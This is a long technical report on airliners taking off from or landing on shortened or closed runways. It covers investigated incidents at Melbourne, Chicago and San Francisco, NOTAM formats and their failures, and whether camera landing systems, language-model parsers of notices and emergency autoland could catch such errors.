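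On 7 September, a Malaysia Airlines Airbus A330 was leaving Melbourne for Kuala Lumpur. Its two pilots had landed on the same runway the previous evening, before that night's closure began. They knew of the works because they had asked about a closed taxiway, but they did not expect them to affect the departure. The notice about the shortened length was fifth of the ten runway notices in their briefing package. They also listened to the ATIS, which included "reduced runway length in operation" and the length, 2,089 metres. Both pilots wrote down the runway and the weather but not the length.

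Each pilot then calculated the take-off on an electronic device. The software's menu offered the full runway and a temporary version for the works. Both chose the full runway, so their figures agreed when they compared them. With that much runway, the software recommended reduced thrust, which airlines use to limit engine wear.

The aircraft left the ground inside the safety zone and crossed the edge of the works at a height of about 7 metres. Its jet blast shook a vehicle violently. The captain had noticed that the runway end lights looked very close, but did not add thrust for fear of startling the first officer, and was worried about abandoning the take-off. Abandoning it late could have been worse, because at the settings used the aircraft needed 3,463 metres to accelerate to its decision speed and then stop, which would have taken it more than 900 metres past the edge of the works.

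The airport paused the works, sent airlines a safety alert and asked that controllers mention the shortened runway in take-off clearances. Airservices Australia, which provides air traffic control, declined because the wording was not standard. Work resumed on 11 September, and Bamboo Airways of Vietnam acknowledged the alert two days later.

On 18 September, a Bamboo Airways Boeing 787 was due to leave for Hanoi at 22:30. The notice about the runway was the sixth of 19 and took effect at 22:35. The crew said they may have overlooked it because it took effect after their scheduled departure. The dispatcher, who prepares the flight's paperwork on the ground, had emailed them that there were no special notices. The aircraft then lost electrical power three times. With the departure running late, the crew skipped their usual final review of the notices.

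The 787 crew lined up at about 22:54. The tower controller knew about the earlier take-off and asked them to confirm that they had the latest ATIS. They said they did, but they had not listened to it because they expected only a small change in wind or pressure. The aircraft crossed the edge of the works at a height of about 4.5 metres.

Both dispatchers had used the correct length in their own calculations. At full thrust, either aircraft could have taken off safely from 2,089 metres, so the dispatchers found no restriction on the flight and did not point out the change. The ATSB found that neither airline had made sure its dispatchers knew what they had to highlight, and both airlines have since revised their procedures.

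### Why the runway looked normal

According to the ATSB, a crew at the start of runway 34 had a view "almost identical to that of a normal runway". The airport had covered the sign that normally shows the take-off length, as the rules required, but the rules did not require a replacement showing the new length. The airport had considered an electronic message board but rejected it because pilots might find it distracting or not realise it was meant for them.

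Six red lights marked the temporary end of the runway, in two groups of three with a gap for aircraft to taxi through. Beyond them were a row of low-intensity lights and the works lights. None of the five pilots recalled noticing anything unusual before starting the take-off. The ATSB judged that a crew could probably have seen the works lights from 2,500 metres away but would have struggled to tell how far away they were.

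A camera would have had the same difficulty, because from 6 metres above the start of a flat runway it views the far end at a very shallow angle. With the camera that Bougacha and colleagues simulated, the temporary end would appear about 2.5 pixels below the horizon and the normal end about 1.5, so the 1,568-metre closure would occupy about one row of pixels. With the finer camera that Bruvik and colleagues simulated, it would occupy about nine rows. At night, the network would have to recognise the six red lights as a runway end.

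The ATSB concluded that a conspicuous sign would probably have alerted both crews. But signs had not worked at Singapore's Changi Airport in 2007, when an Airbus A340 crew took off using figures for 4,000 metres of runway with only 2,500 available. The airport had put the new length on the existing sign and placed another reading "SHORTENED RUNWAY" on the opposite side of the runway, in the usual black on yellow. The crew did not recall either sign. Singapore's investigators noted that the sign with the new length had nothing to attract attention. This supports using ICAO's orange signs, which pilots in European and American airport trials understood and accepted.

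### Changes since Melbourne

The ATSB now considers the gap in ICAO's sign standards closed. Under Amendment 18, the orange signs must be retroreflective, and ICAO recommends adding two flashing lights where a sign needs to stand out more. Australia still has to write the signs into its own rules. CASA, the country's aviation regulator, expected to do so by the third quarter of 2026, according to its *Question on Notice* (2026), a written answer to the Australian Senate. The ATSB's *Reduced runway length visual aids (CASA)* still listed the matter as open in May 2026.

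According to Australian Flying, since 19 March 2026 controllers have told departing crews about a reduced runway length when giving taxi instructions, and arriving crews when they first contact the tower. The ATIS gives the affected runway and the notice number. An earlier proposal, in the ATSB's *Assurance of receipt of essential aerodrome information (Airservices Australia)*, would have started the message with "caution" and required it to include the available distances. The adopted wording refers crews to the notice instead. This may help software, which can look up a notice by its number, more than it helps a crew short of time.

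The ATSB asked ICAO to consider requiring controllers to make sure that crews know about hazards such as a shortened runway, and the question remains open. ICAO replied in its *Safety Recommendation* that changing its standards may have merit and that it would refer the matter to a technical panel.

After the two take-offs, Melbourne Airport stopped operating with a shortened runway, rather than adding signs, and finished the work during two-hour night closures of both runways.

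### A relocated threshold at Chicago

In the United States, controllers have included the word "shortened" in clearances since 2011, partly because of events at Chicago O'Hare between May and September 2009. *What's on Your Runway?* (Rosenkrans, 2012), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes these events. The airport had closed the eastern end of Runway 10/28. This moved the threshold for aircraft heading west, which use Runway 28, and left 2,829 metres for use in either direction. American controllers call this a relocated threshold.

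On 14 May, the crew of an MD-80 airliner made a visual approach to Runway 28 and touched down on the closed part. They saw the construction barricades and went around. The airline community had received briefings about the construction work, but the ATIS text that crews could print on the flight deck left out the relocated threshold.

The yellow chevrons on the closed pavement met the standard but were hard to see from a distance. Workers had removed the old markings, leaving clean concrete that looked like fresh white paint from the air. Afterwards, those involved asked whether the site had looked "too normal". The airport doubled the width of the chevrons, ground down the original touchdown area and painted the cleaned patches black to match the tyre rubber around them. It also installed flashing lights at the new threshold.

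This is the clearest real example of the problem with scrubbed markings that the FAA warns about, and it misled pilots who could see the whole scene from the cockpit. A network could make the same mistake, because the clean patches lay where its training labels would put the threshold. The black paint might help a network as well as a pilot, but it would also create a surface unlike any in the training images.

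Other crews missed the closure while using the runway in the opposite direction. On 6 May, two aircraft landed on Runway 10 and rolled into the closed area at its far end. The closure had begun a day earlier than planned. The notices were correct, but placards in the control tower still showed the old date. Camera guidance on such an approach would have been accurate, because the threshold of Runway 10 had not moved and the closure affected only the landing roll.

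On 9 September, the crew of an MD-10 told the controller that they were too heavy for a runway with 2,461 metres available. They then took off from an intersection on Runway 10 with only 1,821 metres ahead of them. Investigators concluded that the aircraft had barely cleared a blast fence, and the airport found damage to the fence the next day. The laptop the crew used for performance calculations reportedly had no link to the notice system. Jim Krieger, a manager at the O'Hare tower, said that in one serious event that year the relevant notice was about number 56 in a list of more than 70, which began with a notice about an unlit windsock.

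Eleven days later, the crew of a Boeing 747 had read the notice but still took off from the same runway believing they had 3,962 metres. The controller had cleared them to taxi to the runway's "full length", and they later cited that phrase as a reason for using the wrong figure. They did not see the barricades until they reached decision speed, and blamed the angle of the sun.

### The closed parallel runway at San Francisco

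On 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 was cleared to land on runway 28R at San Francisco. The parallel runway, 28L, was closed that night for construction, with its runway and approach lights off. The crew expected to see two lit runways. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose findings the ATSB summarises, they mistook 28R for 28L and lined up with the taxiway to the right of 28R, where four aircraft were waiting. The crew went around, passing about 18 metres above one of them.

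The crew had a notice of the closure both in their flight paperwork and in a message sent to the aircraft. The NTSB found that the way the notice was presented did not convey its importance, and warned that pilots can miss a relevant item among less relevant ones.

A lighted X was flashing on the closed runway, but it did not attract the Air Canada crew's attention. In the FAA's later trials, pilots could recognise such a marker from well over a mile away, but they knew in advance it would be there. The NTSB also pointed out that the marker was not designed for this mistake. It warns crews not to land on the runway where it stands, and this crew were not trying to land there.

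A network trained to choose a runway by its position, such as "the right-hand one of two", could make a similar mistake. With the left runway dark, the two most prominent strips in view might be the open runway and the taxiway. Software that compares detected strips with stored coordinates and widths would have a good chance of rejecting the taxiway, but whether it did so early enough would depend on the accuracy of the aircraft's position estimate.

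### Fatal accidents at Mexico City and Taipei

Western Airlines flight 2605, a DC-10 from Los Angeles, reached Mexico City before dawn on 31 October 1979. The airport had closed runway 23 Left for repaving. The crew had to follow the radio guidance for that runway and then move across to land on the parallel runway, 23 Right. They landed on 23 Left in fog and hit a truck. The crash killed 72 of the 88 people on board and one person on the ground.

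Singapore Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 179 people on board, crashed at Taipei's international airport on 31 October 2000. The crew meant to take off from runway 05L in poor weather but turned onto the parallel runway, 05R, which was partly closed for works and open only for taxiing. The aircraft struck construction equipment and pits, and 83 people died. Taiwanese investigators, whose findings the ATSB also summarises, concluded that the crew knew about the closure and should have been able to see the existing signs, lights and markings. But the entrance to 05R had no closure markings, and ICAO's standards did not require them there. The investigators thought adequate warnings might have been a last defence.

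### What a camera or a notice check could have caught

The table gives a judgement for each case. "Notice check" means software that searches the notices in force for the runway the crew plan or are cleared to use. The judgements assume that the software reads the notices correctly.

| Case | Camera alone | Notice check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne take-offs, 2023 | Unlikely; the closed length filled about one row of pixels | Yes, if it used the actual departure time |
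| Chicago, landing on Runway 28, 2009 | Doubtful until the barricades were close | Yes |
| Chicago, landings on Runway 10, 2009 | Unlikely; the near threshold was normal | Yes, if it had the new start date |
| San Francisco, 2017 | Possibly, with stored runway positions | No; the assigned runway was open |
| Mexico City, 1979 | Unlikely in fog | No; the assigned runway was open |
| Taipei, 2000 | Possibly, by reading the painted runway number, but the weather was poor | No; the planned runway was open |

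The notice check works well when the crew use the runway they intended to use but are wrong about its condition. It fails when they are on the wrong strip of pavement, as in both fatal accidents. To catch that error, the software would need to check the runway the aircraft is lined up with, which it can identify only from a camera or another position source.

Even this alarm would have been hard to time at Mexico City, because the approved procedure took the aircraft towards the closed runway for most of the descent. An early alarm would have sounded on every correct approach, so a useful one would have had to wait until the crew should have moved across to the open runway.

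At Melbourne, software that checked for notices in force at the 787's scheduled departure time of 22:30 would have missed the shortened runway, because the restriction began at 22:35. A second check at line-up would have found it.

Software that took the Melbourne broadcast literally would also have moved the threshold at the wrong end of the runway. One version of the ATIS that the Bamboo crew heard described runway 34 as operating "with displaced threshold for all operations", but the displaced threshold was that of runway 16, the same pavement used in the opposite direction.

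In September 2021, two crews landing on runway 11 at Darwin applied a threshold displacement that was meant for runway 29, at the other end. They touched down 1,153 and 932 metres along a runway that was already shortened at the far end, and both stopped before the cones. A camera could have helped here, because the threshold of runway 11 was in its normal place with its normal markings. The stored record of that threshold was also still correct, and ordinary camera guidance would have brought both aircraft to the right touchdown point.

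Checking notices also depends on the notice being available. In 2001, a Boeing 757 took off from a closed runway at Denver after a system failure affected the notice and a controller cleared the flight. Only something visible on the pavement could have warned that crew. The NTSB then recommended that the FAA require physical devices or other clear indications to show crews that a runway is closed.

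### Limits of case reports

Melbourne comes closest to giving a failure rate. The ATSB reports about 30 departures a night during the shortened-runway periods, which covered at most about 62 nights, and no other overruns. Two overruns in some 1,900 departures is roughly one in 900. But investigators studied these works because the overruns had happened, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate at works elsewhere. It also leaves out any crew who missed the notice but took off safely, for example because a lighter aircraft left the ground well before the temporary end. Some Melbourne controllers were telling crews about the shorter runway on their own initiative, which would have hidden further mistakes. The other cases have no count of flights.

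Rosenkrans reports that when American controllers began adding "shortened" to clearances, pilots at Lafayette in Louisiana often replied by asking which end had closed and by how much. Some admitted they had not known the runway was shortened until they heard the word. Flights warned in this way would not appear in any accident file, but they suggest that crews miss the notice much more often than the investigated cases indicate.

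People's reasons for making these mistakes apply only partly to software. In 2007, a Boeing 777 crew at Auckland knew that the runway was due to be shortened, but they had landed there while the restriction was temporarily lifted and came to think of the runway as normal. Software that checks each notice afresh has no memory of the last landing, and it checks the 56th notice as thoroughly as the first. The MD-80 crew at Chicago, however, understood what the barricades meant as soon as they saw them. A runway detector trained without examples of barricades could easily ignore them.

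Software errors would also be distributed differently from crew errors. At Melbourne, nearly all of about 30 crews a night got the length right, and the two that did not were 11 days apart. If every aircraft carried the same network and the same stored runway data, a mistake about a moved threshold could recur on every approach until the works ended.

Even the Melbourne investigation had no cockpit voice recordings of the two take-offs, because they were overwritten as the aircraft flew on to their destinations. Its account of what the pilots noticed therefore relies on later interviews. Investigators also had no picture of the works lights from the start of the runway, so engineers cannot run a detector on the view those crews had.

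## Notices to pilots as a data source for software

Most of the crews in those investigations had the right notice on board but overlooked it, so checking the notices automatically looks like an obvious remedy. Whether it works depends on what airport operators put in the notices and how quickly they publish and correct them.

### One runway notice, field by field

A NOTAM in the international format has one free-text field and several fixed fields, which hold the airport, the start and end times, any daily schedule and a five-letter code for the subject. *NOTAM Summary*, a page on a third-party briefing website, shows a short example from the Bahamas.

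| Field | Content | What software can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A0015/26 | Identify it as notice 15 of 2026 in series A |
| Subject code | QMRLL | Look it up: MR means runway, LL means usable for a stated length and width |
| Airport | MYEF | Look it up: Exuma International Airport |
| Start | 13 January 2026, 11:01 UTC | Compare it with the clock |
| End | Until further notice | Store it, but there is no date to act on |
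| Free text | "RWY 12/30 USEABLE LENGTH OF 7500FT AND WIDTH OF 150FT" | Extract the runway and two numbers |
| Added line | A disclaimer by the US NOTAM office of the accuracy of foreign notices | Nothing |

A few lines of ordinary code can handle every row except the free text, and even there the runway and the numbers are easy to extract. Working out what the numbers mean for an aircraft on approach is much harder. The notice gives a usable length of 7,500 feet (2,286 metres) but not the end at which that length begins. If the operator has closed pavement at the end where runway 12 starts, an aircraft landing on runway 12 needs a new aiming point. If the closed pavement is at the other end, the aiming point stays the same but the aircraft has less room to stop. The same words could also record a new survey of a runway with no closed pavement.

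The permanent record is much more precise. The FAA's entry for runway 10/28 at Baltimore/Washington International Airport gives a threshold displacement of 550 feet for runway 10 and 700 feet for runway 28, and lists a tree as the obstacle in both cases. A program could move an aiming point using that entry, but not using the Exuma notice.

### Notices that are hard to classify

A second *NOTAM Summary* page, for Arthur's Town in the Bahamas, shows a notice valid from 18 February to 4 March 2026. The notice temporarily opens runway 14/32 to six aircraft, identified by registration, while the airport remains closed. It also cites a supplement to the country's official aeronautical publication.

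The runway was open to the six aircraft and closed to all others. A keyword search would find "opening" and "available" as well as "closed", and the subject code, QMRAP, means only that the runway is available with prior permission. To determine whether the runway is open, a program needs the aircraft's registration.

The briefing website misclassified two runway notices even though the correct category was available in a fixed field. The summary at the top of both pages counts one active notice and no runway notices, but the active notice on each page is about a runway and has the runway code. The site files both under "General Information". A hurried pilot might rely on this automated summary, which was wrong about the most important fact.

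Conversely, a notice can imply that a runway is closed without mentioning it. *NOTAM Summary* displays one for a US Army airfield that reads only "AERODROME CLSD". Software that looks only for runway closures would discard it.

### How many notices, and how many matter

Serial numbers show roughly how many notices a country issues. The Bahamas issued number 15 in series A on 13 January and number 67 on 18 February, or about 1.4 notices a day for a small country. Large countries issue far more, and the notices for a single airline flight cover its departure airport, destination, alternates and the airspace between.

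Much of this is irrelevant to any one flight. The page for Exuma also includes a closed parking gate and a crane with an orange flag at Nassau, about 125 nautical miles away. Three of the Army airfield's notices took effect within six minutes on 2 March 2026 and expire on 1 May. Only one would matter to a camera landing system, the report that the lights guiding pilots down to runway 22 are out of service. The others ban hovering over the front ramp and refer crews to another publication for arrival procedures.

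There is less evidence on how many notices are stale. An open-ended notice, like the one from Exuma, has no end date, so software can't determine from the notice alone whether it is stale. It would have to check the permanent record to see whether the authorities had since made the change permanent.

### Digital NOTAMs

A digital NOTAM holds the information in a conventional NOTAM as structured data. The main format is the Aeronautical Information Exchange Model (AIXM), which the FAA and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, developed together. AIXM describes an airport as a set of linked objects. A runway is one object, and each of its two directions is a separate object with its own threshold, declared distances and operating status.

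Each object has a permanent identifier and a baseline, which corresponds to the surveyed state. A temporary change is a separate record containing only the altered values and the period for which they apply. To find the state of the runway at time t, software calculates

state(t) = baseline + every temporary change with start ≤ t < end

This removes the ambiguity in the Exuma notice, as long as the entry form requires the operator to give the new distances for each direction. When the period ends, the baseline automatically applies again.

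Structured data can still contain mistakes. At Melbourne in 2023, a recorded broadcast reported a displaced threshold at the wrong end of the runway. An employee choosing from a menu could make the same error, and software would accept the record because its format would be valid.

The United States has replaced part of its NOTAM system with the FAA's new NOTAM Management Service, which is hosted in the cloud and exchanges data in near-real time. In its *NOTAM Management Service (NMS) FAQs*, the FAA says it is concentrating on producing digital data, which outside companies can use to make maps and plain-language briefings. The FAA's plan therefore leaves most of the work of making notices usable by pilots and software to others.

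The timetable slipped slightly. The US Department of Transportation had expected the new service to replace the US NOTAM System, the older of the two legacy systems, in February 2026. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2026) told its members that the changeover would happen between midnight and 4 a.m. Eastern time on 18 April, and that operators should not notice any difference afterwards. The FAA had planned to retire both legacy systems after late spring, but according to General Aviation News' *First Phase of NOTAM Overhaul Completed* (2026), the second was still due to be retired later in the year.

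The FAA points out that the previous administration had not expected to finish until late 2027, so the project is ahead of that schedule. But the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) that the FAA had developed neither a reliable cost estimate nor an integrated schedule for its wider air traffic control modernisation.

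The NBAA said operators would notice no difference with the FAA's new system for carrying notices. The drawback is that operators can still publish ambiguously worded notices.

A 2021 European Union regulation, Common Project One, set the end of 2025 as the target date for exchanging aeronautical information as structured data. Some countries may not have met that target, and crews in Europe still receive NOTAMs as text. Software designers in late 2026 therefore have to plan for both formats, sometimes on the same flight.

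### When the system fails

In January 2023, the US NOTAM system shut down and the FAA grounded flights nationwide. FLYING's *DOT Completes Phase 1 of NOTAM System Overhaul* attributes the shutdown to an accidental file deletion. The Department of Transportation says it was one of several outages that led the FAA to speed up its replacement of the system.

The next nationwide ground stop came on 13 November 2026 (Altman and Rogoway, 2026, *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S*). The cause was a telecommunications outage due to overloaded routers, not the notices, according to CBS News' *BWI flights largely return to normal after nationwide ground stop* (2026). The new NOTAM service might work and still be out of reach if the network that carries its data fails.

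Software can handle a total outage fairly easily, because it gets no reply and can report that. Partial failures are more dangerous, because a feed that delivers yesterday's notices or loses an hour of messages makes the airport look unchanged. The FAA promised that notices already active before midnight would remain available through all normal channels during the April changeover. The NBAA's account mentions no such promise for notices issued during those four hours, and the FAA recommended its own search page for the most timely information. Airports often close runways at that time of night. Baltimore's monthly closures of its main runway intersection run from 2:00 to 4:30 a.m., according to the Maryland Aviation Administration's *Scheduled Runway Intersection Closures* (2025).

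### Language models that read notices

Because most notices are still text, researchers have tried using language models to turn them into structured data. *NOTAM-Evolve* (2025) includes a prompt for classifying runway notices as closed, limited or open, with keywords and subject codes for each class. The model must also identify whether a restriction affects take-offs, landings or both, and assume both if the notice does not specify. It records which types of flight are affected, and which aircraft if the notice mentions wingspan, size category or number of engines.

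Assuming both is a cautious default. But the classes are too coarse to distinguish some changes that matter for camera-based detection. A displaced threshold and a runway reserved for small aircraft would both be classed as "limited", although only the first changes the aiming point.

The two Bahamian notices would also fit the prompt poorly, because their codes, MRLL and MRAP, are not among those it lists (MRLC, MRLT, MRAH and the catch-all MRXX). A good model could still classify them from the text, but the aircraft categories have no place for a list of six registrations. "Limited" would be the best available answer for Arthur's Town, and a program that treated a limited runway as usable would send aircraft not on the list to a closed airport. The prompt also restricts the model to runway messages, so a model that followed it literally would skip the notice that closed the whole Army airfield.

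*Knots* (2025) presents a large collection of NOTAMs annotated by experts and tests different ways to prompt a model. In one set-up, the prompt includes five worked examples, each pairing a notice with the correct structured output. The examples cover notices with mixed content, notices that require a good deal of inference, and standard abbreviations, such as "RWY 09L CLSD" for a runway closure. *Knots* also tests whether explicit reasoning steps improve accuracy on the difficult cases.

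Another technique is self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and the software takes the most common answer. If each answer had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of five would be wrong only about 0.1 per cent of the time. But when a notice is ambiguous, the model is likely to give the same wrong answer each time, and the agreement could be mistaken for reliability.

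Both studies date from November 2025. Language models have improved since then, and newer ones should have little trouble with abbreviations. They still cannot recover a fact that the operator left out, such as which end of the Exuma runway the usable length starts from.

A single accuracy figure would be a poor guide to safety. Suppose a model classifies 99 per cent of notices correctly, and each flight receives 70, one of which closes the destination runway. The model misses that closure on one flight in a hundred. If its errors on the other 69 notices are all false closures, it also reports at least one false closure on half of all flights (1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5), and crews would soon learn to ignore it. A useful test would report missed closures and false closures separately, and would also count errors in times and distances.

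A test of software that reads notices to pilots would have to compare its answers with the actual state of the runway. The experts who label a dataset record what each notice means, and a model scores a point when it agrees with them, without anyone checking the airport. If an operator has reopened a runway but forgotten to cancel the notice, a model that answers "closed" is marked correct. If the operator never issued a notice, the dataset doesn't include the closure at all. Reading accuracy is therefore an upper limit on how often the software is right about the runway, except when a misreading happens to cancel out an error in the notice.

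### Planned closures

Baltimore's longest runway, 10/28, closed for resurfacing and new lighting on 22 July 2026. The Maryland Aviation Administration's *Runway 10-28 Rehabilitation* (2025), an advisory dated 25 September 2025, gave airport tenants the date 300 days ahead. The public announcement, *BWI Thurgood Marshall Airport to Advance Major Runway Rehabilitation Project This Summer* (2026), came a week before the closure.

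Such long notice is normal for big projects. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Airport Construction Impact Report* (2026) lists runway works into 2028, including a 75-day closure of Boston's runway 9/27 in autumn 2025 and another closure of the same length planned for 2026.

The Baltimore airport's pages and the news reports about the Miami closures described below don't include the NOTAMs or their issue times, so other announcements are the best available guide to timing.

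| Closure | Announcement | Timing relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, runway 10/28 | Advisory to tenants, 25 September 2025 | 300 days before |
| Baltimore, runway 10/28 | Public announcement, 15 July 2026 | 7 days before |
| Easton, Maryland, whole airport | Public notice, 6 March 2026 | 45 days before the planned start, which was then postponed |
| Miami, all runways, 6 September 2026 | Airport statement | Within about an hour after the accident |
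| Miami, three runways, 25 November 2026 | Airport and FAA statements | Same evening, after the overrun |

BWI Marshall Airport in Baltimore closed runway 10-28 on the scheduled date but reopened it later than the 8 October date it had announced. It extended the closure to 17 October, and the runway reopened on the afternoon of the 15th. The text of the airport's *Runway 10-28 Rehabilitation* page gives the extended date and the actual reopening, but the list of questions below it still gives 8 October.

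A program that kept the original end date would have treated the runway as open for a week while crews were still working on it. A program with the extended date would have treated it as closed for about two days after it reopened, which is inefficient but not dangerous. Because the end date in a notice is a forecast, a safe program would need confirmation that the runway had reopened before treating it as open.

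The night work was harder to describe because rebuilding the intersection with runway 15R/33L meant closing both runways at certain hours. The 2025 advisory set these closures at 49 hours a week for August and most of September. A revision, the Maryland Aviation Administration's *Runway 10-28 Rehabilitation* (2026), cut them to 42 by removing Sunday nights and starting an hour later on three other nights. It also left out Labor Day weekend. The revised hours all fall within the old ones, so a program that missed the revision would, by luck, have mistaken open runways for closed ones and not the reverse. The revision is dated 9 July 2025, evidently a mistake for 2026.

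Even the correct schedule is easy to misread. The advisory lists one closure as Tuesday from midnight to 6 a.m., while the airport's web page lists it as "Monday" night, 12 a.m. to 6 a.m. A program that parsed the web page literally would treat the runway as closed 24 hours early and as open during the actual closure. NOTAMs avoid some of this ambiguity by using UTC, but a closure that starts at 10 p.m. on Tuesday in Baltimore then starts at 02:00 on Wednesday, so the days in a weekly schedule have to shift too.

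Some closures start later than planned. Easton Airport (2026) had planned to reopen runway 15/33 on 13 April and to close completely from 20 to 23 April, with back-up dates until 27 April. WGMD's *Easton Airport Modernization Project Continues* (2026) reported that by 8 May the full closure had not yet happened and runway 15/33 was closed. A program still using the March dates would have wrongly treated the airport as closed in April and runway 15/33 as open in May.

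### Sudden closures

At about 8:40 p.m. on 25 November 2026, a FedEx MD-11 cargo aircraft from Memphis ran off the end of runway 26R at Miami. Three of the airport's four runways closed at first, and two had reopened by Thursday morning, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FedEx MD-11 Overruns Runway in Miami*. No notice could have announced this closure in advance, because it began when the aircraft left the pavement.

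The first official message to reach airlines may not have been a NOTAM. Airways' *FedEx MD-11F Overruns Runway at Miami International Airport* describes how the FAA, citing a disabled aircraft, ordered a ground stop for Miami-bound flights from areas covered by eight control centres. The FAA later replaced the ground stop with a programme of delays. Its traffic managers issue these orders through a channel separate from NOTAMs, and the orders hold flights at their departure airports without specifying which runways are usable.

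An accident on 6 September gives a slightly better idea of the delay. A Boeing 767 overran another Miami runway at about 2 p.m. According to the airport's statement in The Pulse of NH's *Cargo plane overruns runway at Miami International Airport, FAA says* (2026), all runways were closed "as of 3:00 p.m." They may have closed within minutes of the accident, and the NOTAM may have come before or after the statement. In the meantime, controllers can stop arrivals by radio, which protects crews long before any database changes.

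Some sudden closures last longer. Chicago Midway unexpectedly closed runway 22L in October 2026 to repair a safety feature, and it was back in use by 17 November, according to *Midway runway reopens in time for Thanksgiving throngs* (Pyke, 2026). The first hours of such a closure resemble Miami's. After a day or two, it resembles a planned closure, with a notice in every briefing, but its end date is probably even less certain.

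Miami also has runway closures that need no notice. FlightAware's *Miami Intl Airport (Miami, FL) MIA Remarks* includes a standing rule that closes runways 12/30 and 08L/26R between 03:00 and 12:00 UTC (10 p.m. to 7 a.m. local time in winter) whenever the other two runways are in use. A program that reads only NOTAMs would miss this rule, and one that reads the permanent record would still need live data on which runways are in use.

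### Updates in flight

A sudden runway closure affects many aircraft that have already left. If an airport receives 30 arrivals an hour and the average flight lasts two and a half hours, about 75 aircraft are on their way to it at any time. Their pre-departure briefings would not include a closure that began a minute ago.

Crews can hear about a temporary runway change from a controller or the ATIS, and airline dispatchers can send them text messages. Onboard software can use these warnings only if the aircraft's systems receive them as data. A controller's spoken instruction is usually the fastest warning, but the software could use it only with speech recognition or if a pilot typed it in.

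In the United States, ground stations also broadcast weather and notices to suitably equipped aircraft through a service called FIS-B. It is popular with private pilots, who have no dispatcher. But according to the FAA's manual for pilots, the service generally leaves out notices that were issued or took effect more than 30 days earlier. Baltimore's runway was closed for 85 days, so unless the operator reissued the notice, an aircraft that depended on the broadcast could have stopped receiving it in late August, about eight weeks before the closure ended.

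## Ways to combine the camera with current notices

Some small aircraft already carry software that checks for airport closures before choosing where to land. Its first version ignored closures. The software does not use a camera, but its designers faced the same problem as designers of camera systems.

### Emergency autoland

Garmin Autoland is an emergency system that lands a small aircraft when the pilot cannot. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button, and it also starts by itself, for instance if the pilot stops responding. It picks an airport, flies a satellite-guided approach based on the published procedure, uses a radio altimeter to time the landing, and brakes to a stop on the runway.

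The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to controllers, warned that the system did not consider closed runways, equipment on the runway or construction when it chose an airport. The FAA added that warning to its standing orders for controllers at the end of that year. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, for pilots, states that the system does not check notices for closed or shortened runways and will not change its route on a controller's instructions.

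According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), recent versions of the software support digital NOTAMs and will not select an airport that is "unambiguously" closed by notice. Not every equipped aircraft has that software, and depending on the version, the system might still choose an airport with a closed runway. The Civil Aviation Authority does not name the data link that carries the notices, and mentions links only for weather data and for a satellite message that tells Garmin the system is active. It also does not mention moved thresholds. Because the approach follows the published procedure, the aircraft would probably aim at the surveyed threshold unless the software applies the change.

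Excluding only unambiguous closures is defensible here because the pilot may be dying and few airports may be within reach, so wrongly ruling out a usable one could be fatal. A healthy airliner crew with another runway available can be more cautious about an unclear notice.

The choice of airport matters all the more because the system will not go around if something is blocking the runway.

Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, as Garmin confirmed in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there safely. Both pilots were conscious, but they left the system on and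 stood ready to take over because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed.

The aircraft announced its intended runway by radio 19 minutes before landing. The tower controller could not direct it, so he cleared it to land on any runway and kept other traffic away. Such a warning can give a tower time to move vehicles off a runway under repair, but not to fill in a trench. Nothing in AIN's account suggests that any runway was closed, so the landing did not test the notice check.

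By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Garmin Autoland, and the King Air's was still the only recorded real-world activation (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

### Runway alerts and cockpit displays

Many airliners and business jets carry a system that announces the runway the aircraft is on or approaching and can call out the distance remaining. Honeywell's *SURF-A Adds Critical Layer for Runway Safety* dates the first version, RAAS, to 2004 and explains that it relies on GPS and a stored runway database. Its successor, SmartRunway, also compares the aircraft's position with stored airport locations, according to Honeywell's *Six Facts About Our Smart Runway Safety Solutions*.

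A runway alerting system can make wrong announcements when a runway changes before the system's database does. Honeywell's *Runway Data Issue Notification* (2024) gives the example of Xianyang in China, where runway 05L/23R was due to close for maintenance. A new runway 603 metres to the north would take over its name, but the alerting system would keep applying the name to the closed runway. A crew cleared to land on the new 05L who lined up with the old one by mistake would hear the name they expected. Honeywell planned to correct this in a later database.

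Temporary works cause the same problem. At Jyväskylä in Finland, construction moved the threshold of runway 30C and left 5,527 feet (1,685 metres) usable. Honeywell's *Runway Data Issue Notification* (2020) warned of incorrect announcements there until the next database release. The database in use, released on 10 June 2020, was based on that year's fourth 28-day publication cycle, and the warning covers changes from the next four cycles. If a temporary threshold is entered in the database, somebody also has to remove it when the works end.

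Displays on pilots' tablets can be more current. General Aviation News (2025) describes an update to the Garmin Pilot app that draws closed runways in red with a yellow X at each end. A clock appears on the runway's label if the closure has set times. Conditional closures appear in yellow, and the pilot has to read the notice for details. A Garmin cockpit guide for the G1000 NXi, an avionics system built into the aircraft, still warns that the aeronautical data on its screens may not include the latest notices.

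After the Melbourne take-offs, the ATSB advised airlines to consider tablet software that makes safety-critical notices clearer. The yellow category suits a pilot, who can read the text and decide, but a camera landing system must either give guidance or withhold it based on the same notice.

### Excluding changed runways before flight

An airline could forbid camera-guided landings on any runway with a temporary change. The dispatcher would check the notices before each flight, and the crew would watch for new ones during the flight.

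The FAA already handles conventional automatic landings much like this. Under its *Potential Flight Hazards*, pilots must check that no current notice for the runway, procedure or ground equipment rules out an automatic landing. They must also tell controllers what they intend to do and be ready to disconnect the system.

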